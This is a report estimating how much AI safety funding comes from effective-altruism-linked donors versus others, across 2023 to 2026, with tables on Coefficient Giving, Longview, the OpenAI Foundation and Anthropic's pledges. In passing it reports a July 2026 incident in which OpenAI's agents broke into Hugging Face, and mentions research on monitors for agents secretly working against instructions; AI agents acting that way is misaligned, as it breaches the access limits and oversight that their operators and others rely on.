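The table compares several possible amounts of outside money for 2025 with the roughly $400 million that Manifund counts in Coefficient Giving's public grants. It assumes that this count includes no outside money, since the old database generally left out grants made with it.

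| Outside donors' AI money in 2025 ($m) | Share of the AI money Coefficient Giving directed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 150 | 27% |

The last row is very unlikely, because it assumes that AI received all the money that did not go to global health over two years. A member of the governance team said that by late 2024 the organisation had helped move "tens of millions" to work on catastrophic risks, which fits better with a figure near the second row. Good Ventures therefore probably still supplied around nine tenths of the AI money, even after the name change.

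### Longview's clients

Longview Philanthropy also directs mostly other people's money. In 2025 it directed over $50 million, at most 3% of it through its Emerging Challenges Fund, which is open to any donor. That fund made six grants that year with $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 per donor.

Most of the rest is hard for outsiders to trace. Longview's private funds for AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy are mainly for people giving more than $100,000. Longview shares reports on these funds only with donors, partly so that it can fund confidential projects.

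Manifund's higher figure of over $60 million comes from a later post by a Longview employee. Manifund also noticed that the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Some of that $177 million increase may be money that Longview directed before 2026 but added to the total late. If Longview directed $60 million in 2025 and nearly $30 million in 2024, those two years account for all of the $89 million, leaving nothing for earlier years. Manifund doubles the six-month increase to forecast 2026, so its forecast could be too high.

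Some of Longview's money also falls outside the core field. At the end of 2025, Longview had four grantmakers for nuclear risks and six for AI. The Digital Sentience Fund supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Its manager wrote that preventing an AI takeover was a consideration but "not the main goal".

### Whose money it is

Suppose a software executive with no connection to EA takes Coefficient Giving's advice and gives $5 million to an AI policy group. The narrow count includes that money, but someone who classifies by donor would put it outside EA.

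Classifying by organisation makes sense if the share is meant to show whose judgement decides what AI safety work gets done. Coefficient Giving offers some clients a custom list of grants, and a group left off the list may never meet the donor. Twenty donors who use the same adviser can also share its blind spots. The October appeal was meant to solve that problem by attracting new funders.

But advised donors can reject a recommendation, choose among causes or stop taking the advice, and they could keep funding a group after Good Ventures withdrew. For a grantee worried about losing its largest funder, the executive's $5 million is independent money. Classifying by donor is therefore a better way to measure how much a grantee depends on one funder.

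Donors to a pooled fund let its staff choose the grants, whereas clients with a custom list approve each grant. Someone compiling an estimate could therefore classify pooled money by the organisation that runs the fund and individually approved grants by donor. Coefficient Giving said in October that its AI work typically involved advising donors on their own giving rather than pooling their money. The new AI fund allows both, so the balance may have shifted since.

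The table applies these rules to a hypothetical year. Good Ventures gives $80 million through Coefficient Giving, outside donors give $20 million on its advice, Longview's clients give $30 million, and funders with no link to either organisation give $70 million. Half of the money from outside donors and Longview's clients goes into pooled funds.

| How advised money is classified | EA-linked money ($m) | EA share of $200m |
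|---|---|---|
| By the organisation that directs it | 130 | 65% |
| Pooled money by organisation, the rest by donor | 105 | 53% |
| By donor, with every outside donor and client treated as non-EA | 80 | 40% |

The last row understates EA's share, because some of Longview's clients and Coefficient Giving's partners surely identify with EA. Nobody outside the two organisations can correct for this without a list of donors and amounts. The best a compiler can do is report advised money separately, so that readers can decide whether to count it as EA money.

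Coefficient Giving also gave Longview early operating support and still refers donors to Longview's funds, so adding the two organisations' totals may count some gifts twice.

### Larger grants

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. Its technical AI safety grants rose faster, from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 awards. Berger wrote that the main shortages were now money and people rather than promising ideas. The team invited proposals on a list of research topics, with a planned budget of $40 million according to Berger and Oehlsen, and shortened its approval process.

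Press totals can miss recent growth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that the organisation had given more than $580 million to AI safety so far. McAleese had counted about $336 million by his last update, and Coefficient Giving reports another $168 million for 2024. Subtracting both from $580 million leaves only about $76 million for 2025, less than half of what technical research alone received that year. The $580 million figure is probably out of date or uses a narrower definition.

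In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Helping to start new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing grants, and he was willing to accept slower growth in 2026 to help create groups that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for founders of such groups.

By September, according to Smith, the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice its 2025 total. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports a July gift for global health that makes up half of the expected total, so AI giving may not have doubled too. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, and Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to spend that much on AI safety alone.

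The largest AI safety award announced in 2026 went to Resolution, a nonprofit formerly called Sequent that plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment. The grant is worth up to $160 million, more than Coefficient Giving gave to all technical AI safety research in 2025. For comparison, Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade safeguards, received $36 million in November 2025.

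According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million of the grant is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, although Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later. Relying on one funder fits poorly with the October appeal, but a new organisation of this size could hardly have found a second in six weeks.

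Suppose that, apart from this grant, EA-linked funders gave $400 million in 2026 and everyone else gave $200 million.

| How the Resolution grant is counted | EA-linked money ($m) | Total ($m) | EA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, because it was missing from the database | 400 | 600 | 67% |
| Certain part only | 508 | 708 | 72% |
| Full amount | 560 | 760 | 74% |

Leaving out the grant changes the share much more than misjudging the conditions. Resolution gives no end date, so anyone who counts money in the year it is spent has to guess how many years to spread the grant over. Resolution will also regrant a small part of the money, which could then be counted twice.

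### Donors from Anthropic

Coefficient Giving is raising its spending partly to prepare for future donors. EA Funds, in announcing its own new AI fund, quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that it wants to create "scalable opportunities" for these donors but that their money is "far from guaranteed".

Many of the outside donors may come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new money from the AI boom. Berger said Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said he had basically no idea how much money would come, because the donors will each decide individually.

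These donors are hard to classify as inside or outside effective altruism. Money from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would come from outside Good Ventures, although he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, when it made its grant to OpenAI in 2017. Other Anthropic shareholders may have no ties to the movement, even if they use the same philanthropic adviser.

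New donors of this kind would spread decisions among more people but might not make the field's income safer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Jaan Tallinn's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would reduce the giving of old and new donors at the same time.

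## Philanthropy from outside effective altruism, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several funders with no origins in EA have begun paying for core-field work. Most of this money comes from AI companies or from people and foundations who owe their wealth to technology companies. Older American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have promised larger sums, but nearly all of their AI money goes to the wide field.

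The table lists the main sums that belong at least partly to the core field.

| Funder or programme | Amount | Date | What it funds | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | October 2023 | Tests of advanced models, biosecurity, cybersecurity | Over $5m paid in the second round; first-round amounts not announced |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10m | December 2023 | Research on aligning AI more capable than people | Announced; some grants paid |
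| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2025 | 27 technical safety projects | Awarded |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $20m (estimate) | 2026 | Technical safety research | Call for proposals closed in May |
| OpenAI, to the Alignment Project | $7.5m | February 2026 | Independent alignment research | Announced |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130m | June 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Near completion in June; recipients not announced |
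| Packard Foundation | $0.45m | 2025 and 2026 | Scientists' meetings on AI risk | Awarded |

### The two programmes of 2023

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The fund had just over $10 million, about as much as Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn as funders alongside the companies.

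The Forum's announcements do not list each funder's contribution. If all eight gave equally, the four philanthropic partners supplied $5 million, including $1.25 million from Tallinn. The earlier calculation for 2023 excluded the whole fund as company money. Excluding only the companies' half would lower that year's EA share from 99% to 95% on the broad count, and from 62% to 59% on the narrow count.

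The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in 2024, to invited researchers working on ways to test what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* gives no amounts. The second round drew over 100 proposals, and 11 winners received more than $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research won a grant to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions. Several other projects concern biological threats or cyberattacks, so a count limited to core AI safety work might exclude some of them.

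OpenAI and Eric Schmidt announced the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, for research on aligning AI systems much more capable than people. The programme offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university groups, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team five months later. Researchers have thanked the programme in academic papers, so OpenAI paid at least some of the grants, but the papers don't show how much of the $10 million it spent.

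### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, now regularly funds technical safety research. Its $10 million for 2025 paid for 27 projects. Most of its other AI money supports beneficial uses of AI or faster AI progress, so its whole AI budget shouldn't be counted as funding for the core field.

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered larger grants, with up to $1 million for focused projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for teams working over several years (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*). Universities, research institutions and nonprofits worldwide could apply. According to Granted AI, the topics included alignment, risk prediction and interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers).

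Manifund estimated the $20 million for 2026 because Schmidt Sciences did not publish a total for the call. Four grants of $5 million would add up to that amount, so a few large awards could make the estimate badly wrong.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has funded

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any other funder in this report. It controls OpenAI but makes its grants separately from the company. According to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other US charity (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)). The foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand.

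The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025. Almost none of it can have gone to AI safety, because $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations that December, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over the next year, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. OpenAI listed four areas for the pledge: curing diseases, economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

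Core-field work falls under AI resilience, which the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas:

- **Model safety** covers whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. Zaremba wants to see more alignment research and more independent institutions that evaluate models.
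- **Biosecurity** favours measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These would help against a pathogen that someone designed with AI, but most compilers would file them under pandemics.
- **Cybersecurity** mainly means helping organisations that can't afford strong defences. A small part concerns security problems that much more advanced AI might cause.
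- **Young people** covers research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships, which belongs to the wide field.

Zaremba gave no split between the four areas and said the OpenAI Foundation would name the grants soon. On 1 October, the foundation's home page still linked to the June essay as the latest news on resilience. In November, none of the ten headlines on its news page announced resilience grantees.

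The foundation's other announcements don't narrow the amount down much. In 2026 it announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, in *Public Data for Health*) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). With the $130 million for resilience, the total is about $405 million, which leaves almost $600 million of the approved commitments unexplained. Some of that presumably went to the foundation's programme on jobs, and some may have gone to resilience.

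Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026. It bases this on the $130 million for resilience and the $1 billion planned for all causes. Splitting the $1 billion equally among the four programmes would also give $250 million each. The table shows how much would go to model safety under different assumptions.

| Model safety's part of the resilience money | If resilience receives $130m | If resilience receives $250m |
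|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13m | $25m |
| 25% (an equal split) | $33m | $63m |
| 50% | $65m | $125m |

Without a published split, the middle row is a reasonable placeholder. On that estimate, the foundation would be a larger funder of the core field than Schmidt Sciences, but counting the full $250 million as core-field funding would overstate its giving to the field fourfold.

### Independent of EA but tied to the AI industry

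AI safety researchers whom EA funders reject can now apply to several other funders, most of which have ties to AI companies. The field therefore depends less on EA, but some of its work is meant to find fault with those companies.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict of interest. Almost all of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a 1% fall in the company's value would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to give away in a year. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board. The foundation's safety committee oversees safety practices across the company. If the foundation paid an outside group to evaluate OpenAI's models, a bad result would reflect badly on the foundation's oversight and could reduce its wealth.

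The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI, and its mission is to make sure that AI benefits humanity. The foundation says it added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee in September. He brings expertise, but he also once advised Open Philanthropy, so the foundation is not completely separate from people connected to effective altruism.

The AI Safety Fund had more protection at first because the independent Meridian Institute ran it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the remaining money directly since then. The fund supports only research on deployed models, which keeps the work relevant to products people use but rules out studying a model before its release.

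EA-linked funders also have ties to the industry, through Tallinn's investments and the donors Coefficient Giving hopes to gain from Anthropic. But Coefficient Giving, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, does not appoint an AI company's board. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That investigation would have been much more awkward if the OpenAI Foundation had paid for it.

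Companies also support outside research directly, though this support is harder to count as philanthropy. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK-run Alignment Project, and both OpenAI and Anthropic run fellowships for outside safety researchers. Anthropic's fellows get money, mentoring and computing power, and typically publish their work (THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026)). The fellowships support research that anyone can use, but they also help the companies recruit.

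Some support comes as credits rather than cash. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for its own model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A tally should list credits separately, because their price may be well above what they cost the company to provide.

The largest company plan, Anthropic's, may add little to the core field. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. According to Olson, much of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company, and the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. Some of the fund's grants may be hard to trace because it will be a limited liability company, which does not have to file the public tax returns that US charities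 do.

### The established foundations

In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. They included Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. Their priorities were democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency, and international rules for AI.

In October 2025 a partly overlapping group of ten launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names Omidyar and MacArthur as co-chairs. The MacArthur Foundation lists the group's interests as the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the members want to weaken AI developers' control over how the technology evolves. Their money is therefore more independent of the industry than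 the OpenAI Foundation's.

The $500 million averages $100 million a year, and the foundations are putting only part of it into a pooled fund. The MacArthur Foundation made $10 million in grants of its own in line with the coalition's aims. Adding those grants to the $500 million would probably count them twice.

The pooled fund announced its first $18.1 million in May 2026. It set aside $10 million for an open call and gave $3 million to the research institute Data & Society for a programme on AI and civic life. The other grants were mostly $500,000 each, though reports disagree on how many there were. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) counts twelve, which at $500,000 each would bring the total to $19 million. Causeartist counts nine, which would bring it to $17.5 million, and smaller grants could account for the remaining $600,000. Either way, about $8 million had gone to named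 organisations, less than 2% of the $500 million.

The recipients include the AI Now Institute and the DAIR Institute, which study AI's social harms; the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism; and Student Defense, which defends students' legal rights. These four do wide-field work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another recipient, works on AI policy more generally, so a compiler could argue for counting a small part of its grant.

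Very little of the established foundations' money has reached the core field. The clearest example of a core-field grant is Packard's for scientists' meetings, which averages $225,000 a year. Packard and McGovern also gave undisclosed amounts to the AI Safety Fund. If 5% of Humanity AI's money eventually went to core-field work, that would be $5 million a year, but the grants so far suggest less.

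Humanity AI's named recipients did not start out with EA funding. The AI Safety Fund overlaps more with EA, since its second-round grantees included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, which EA-linked funders also support. Packard and McGovern therefore helped pay for groups that rely on EA money, but because they gave through a pooled fund, this is weak evidence that either foundation would have chosen those groups itself.

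## Tallies published in 2026 and the shares they imply

Manifund's bulletin lists Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation alongside the EA-linked funders, so readers can use it to calculate the EA share for a whole year. Manifund published the first version in mid-2026 and had substantially revised several of its forecasts by 1 November.

| Funder | 2025, first version ($m) | 2025, November version ($m) | 2026 forecast, first version ($m) | 2026 forecast, November version ($m) |
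|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview | 60 | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | No figure | Not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| AISTOF | No figure | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
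| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | No figure | Not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | No figure | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |

The first version listed a single amount for AISTOF ($10 million) and for the Long-Term Future Fund ($3 million), with no clear year. Both amounts are almost certainly for 2026, because Manifund ordered the rows by expected 2026 giving and they fit that order. AISTOF comes between Schmidt Sciences at $20 million and Manifund itself at $6 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund comes last.

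Several of these funders are new. Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to distribute several donors' money through a faster version of SFF's process. The broad count below includes Manifund because it names Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund among its funders. It also includes BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that receives money from Coefficient Giving and began making grants in 2026. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. The calculation treats it and the small GTR AI Safety Fund as outside EA, though some of their donors may belong to the movement.

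| | 2025, first version | 2025, November version | 2026 forecast, first version | 2026 forecast, November version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ($m) | 541 | 566 | 1,793 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 74% | 72% | 56% | 54% |
| EA share, narrow count | 91% | 88% | 81% | 70% |
| EA share, broad count | 98% | 98% | 85% | 79% |

If the two unclear entries are 2025 money, the first version implies shares of 72% for Coefficient Giving and 89% on the narrow count, close to the November figures.

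The OpenAI Foundation and Astralis account for almost the whole drop in effective altruism's share between 2025 and 2026. Without them, the November forecast gives 87% on the narrow count and 98% on the broad count, nearly the same as the year before. Manifund's compiler noted in the first version that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that publicity around AI had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the field.

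### How reliable the inputs are

Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 is the total of grants from two funds. Its AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund lists 43 worth $85.0 million. The second fund also pays for work unrelated to AI, but leaving it out lowers the narrow share for 2025 only from 88% to 86%.

Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, about twice its total for 2024. That figure puts the narrow share at 87%. If the $351 million excludes policy grants, as the 2024 total may, then Manifund's higher number could be about right even though it includes some unrelated work.

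The $1 billion forecast for 2026 has better support than most of the others. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that it was on track to commit more than that across the same AI portfolio, and that it had committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025. Its public database lags far behind, and on 1 November it listed $286.9 million from the two funds for 2026, less than a third of the forecast. The missing grants included one of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Many of these awards last several years, so the $1 billion overstates what grantees will spend in 2026.

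The forecast is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's expected total of $2 billion for all causes, since GiveWell accounts for $1 billion and biosecurity for more than $150 million so far. Either the $2 billion estimate is out of date or some of the GiveWell money is for other years.

In November Manifund changed its forecast for Longview to $200 million, a target from Longview's since-deleted hiring materials. Manifund had made its first forecast by doubling a half-year increase. Longview now reports directing over $75 million in 2025, although Manifund's table still lists $60 million. These corrections change the EA share less than their size suggests, because Longview's money is in both the numerator and the denominator.

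The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation affects the share more, and it is a guess. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, only some of which will go to model safety.

The figure for Astralis is nearly as uncertain. Astralis publishes no totals on its website, and the $100 million is a target for the year, taken from an August job posting. According to the posting, Astralis had already mobilised more than $60 million.

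The table changes one input of the November forecast for 2026 at a time.

| Change | Coefficient Giving's share | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 70% | 79% |
| OpenAI Foundation at $130m | 58% | 75% | 85% |
| OpenAI Foundation at $63m (model safety only, if it gets a quarter of $250m) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Longview at $350m | 50% | 73% | 81% |
| Astralis classified as EA-linked on both counts | 54% | 76% | 85% |
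| Coefficient Giving at $750m | 47% | 66% | 76% |

The row for the OpenAI Foundation's model safety funding is the closest to the core field, but it applies a stricter standard to the foundation than to other funders. Macroscopic's $100 million, for example, also covers other causes.

Some money appears in two rows. The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August that it was closing and would spend its remaining $2.8 million or so mainly through Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. Manifund says such overlaps shouldn't substantially change the overall picture. The shares support this, since removing Lightcone Commons and BlueDot entirely raises the narrow share from 70% to 73% and leaves the broad share at 79%.

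Missing funders are a bigger problem. The first version left out Astralis, which expected to give as much in 2026 as Macroscopic. Neither version has a row for the Future of Life Institute, whose accounts show $26.7 million in grants for 2025. Adding those grants would lower the narrow share for 2025 from 88% to 84%. The 98% broad share is more sensitive to omissions, since Schmidt Sciences is the only non-EA funder listed as giving money in 2025. If Manifund missed $50 million from other non-EA funders, the broad share was 90%.

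### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's counts

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of the field who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, published a second tally in October 2026. Her map puts funding for work on existential risk from AI at $2.879 billion, of which $2.034 billion, or 71%, comes from Coefficient Giving.

That is close to the 72% for 2025, but the map covers many years and mixes past grants with projections and transfers between affiliated organisations. Excluding the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is projected to give in 2026 lowers the share to 55% ($1.034 billion out of $1.879 billion).

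The $1.034 billion is plausible for past grants, though a little high. McAleese counted about $336 million from 2017 on, and Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, for a total of about $855 million. Grants already made in 2026, or a wider definition of AI risk, could explain the difference.

Transfers between affiliates, by contrast, lower Coefficient Giving's share because they inflate the total for other funders. FLI, for instance, moved about $188 million to two affiliates in 2022. If the map counts both those transfers and the original gift, removing the transfers would raise Coefficient Giving's share from 55% to 61%.

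Weiss-Blatt published an earlier total in *2023*, a Techdirt article from the start of 2024. She wrote that EA organisations had given half a billion dollars to the field since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy and the rest from SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Her definition excluded near-term concerns such as fairness, privacy and effects on jobs, so it matches the core field. McAleese's figures for the same four funders come to about $431 million, which suggests her total was roughly right. Her total can't be used to calculate an EA share, though, because she took the data from EA organisations' websites and from portals that collect their grants.

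She later added $665 million for FLI, a donation that those sources had left out, to the totals from two summaries, $500 million and $883 million. She gave the results as about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and concluded that EA funding for AI existential risk was "over $1 Billion". *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, preserves her post.

The $665 million is the paper value of Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift. The gift was probably worth $391 million to $542 million in the end, which would make the smaller total $0.9 billion to $1.0 billion and the larger one $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion. Both totals still include money that FLI kept in reserve.

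Adding the gift also makes Buterin the largest donor, since his $665 million exceeds the $580 million that The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributed to Open Philanthropy in November 2025. That same month, Weiss-Blatt described Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor, which is true of regular grantmaking but not of a total that includes the coins at full value.

### The political use of the totals

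Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports how David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the billion-dollar figure. In November 2025, Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI, and he cited Weiss-Blatt's research. As evidence that their "propaganda money" had worked, he pointed to a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

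The funding total doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers money to study or reduce existential risk, much of which pays for technical research that the public never sees. The difference between the two countries could have many other causes. Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the network's backers, but the FTX Future Fund's $32 million in AI safety awards is about 3% of $1 billion.

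An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers these donors talk about. Adelstein's reply is stronger, because a campaign about extinction should have made people fear extinction. By September 2026 his argument had become weaker, because a Politico poll had found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The poll doesn't show whether donors, AI companies' warnings or the technology itself had changed people's minds.

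Adelstein and Weiss-Blatt also disagree about how to read her map. It contains hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs, which Adelstein takes as evidence of a fragmented field. Weiss-Blatt calls the field a "top down" movement because so much of the money comes from a few donors. Both descriptions can be accurate, since groups that share a funder may not coordinate. Sacks has also spoken of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a LessWrong commentary on his podcast remarks, dismisses this as one of his hallucinations but does not offer a different count.

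*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gives the largest total. It claims that EA donors and people connected to Anthropic have already deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion, or 66%, of the amount deployed.

Neither amount measures AI safety philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds causes such as global health and farm animals, and the $855 million it had given to AI by the end of 2025 would be about 22% of the $3.9 billion. The $5.9 billion covers a wider set of donors, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The group puts these donors' combined political giving, which is not philanthropy, at more than $611 million.

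Buzzetti goes further in the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, writing that the organisations have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That description would count every malaria grant as a partisan donation. The summary and the press release also differ on whose political donations went 99.8% to Democrats. The summary applies the percentage to the whole $611 million, while the press release applies it only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

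The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive. It points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The newspaper also quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning that its parent political group takes money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. These ties are a reason to check the report's numbers, but they don't make the numbers wrong. The mismatch between the report's totals and its claims is better evidence against it.

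By September 2026 the EA label had become a political target. Forlini reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that a senior Pentagon official called the ideology "dangerous". Such attacks give donors a reason to give privately or avoid the label, and either would make the EA share harder to measure.

### What Anthropic's share sale could add

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. The company, its founders and its staff have together promised to donate more than the total in any existing tally, but nearly all of that wealth is still in shares.

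| Source | Approximate value | Share price used | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | $87.64 | Company has transferred the shares; no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23bn | $95 | Many employees can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | $53bn | $95 | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | $83 | Not legally binding; restrictions on sales last up to a year |

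These values change with the share price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, collects them from the share-sale filing and press estimates. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that the first three rows were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share, and calculates that their value had fallen to $144 billion by 23 November. In early December, Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which would make the same promises worth about $198 billion.

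The founders' pledge is the largest amount and the least certain. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it at $79.4 billion in October using the latest private share price. The same shares were worth about $33 billion more at the offer price a few weeks later. Under the filing's terms, the founders can revoke the pledge, and they have not decided when they will give or to whom.

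Employees' money should arrive sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, in which the company matches longer-serving employees' pledged shares three to one and newer employees' one to one. Many of these shares will go into donor-advised funds, which have no legal minimum yearly payout. A tally that counts transfers into these funds would therefore record the money years before a charity receives it.

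The payments and commitments that Anthropic has announced so far are much smaller, and none of those Canelakes lists is philanthropy for the core field:

- $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which the first $500,000 has gone to four local organisations.
- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs.
- $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI.
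- $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This is political spending rather than charity.

According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe wrote in May 2026 that AI wealth could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Her estimate, a common one for the longer-term effect, covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Associated Press reports her yearly figure as at least $37 billion, which implies that donors would give away at least a tenth of the assets each year. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rounds the yearly figure to $40 billion and also treats it as a projection rather than a commitment, as Stan notes.

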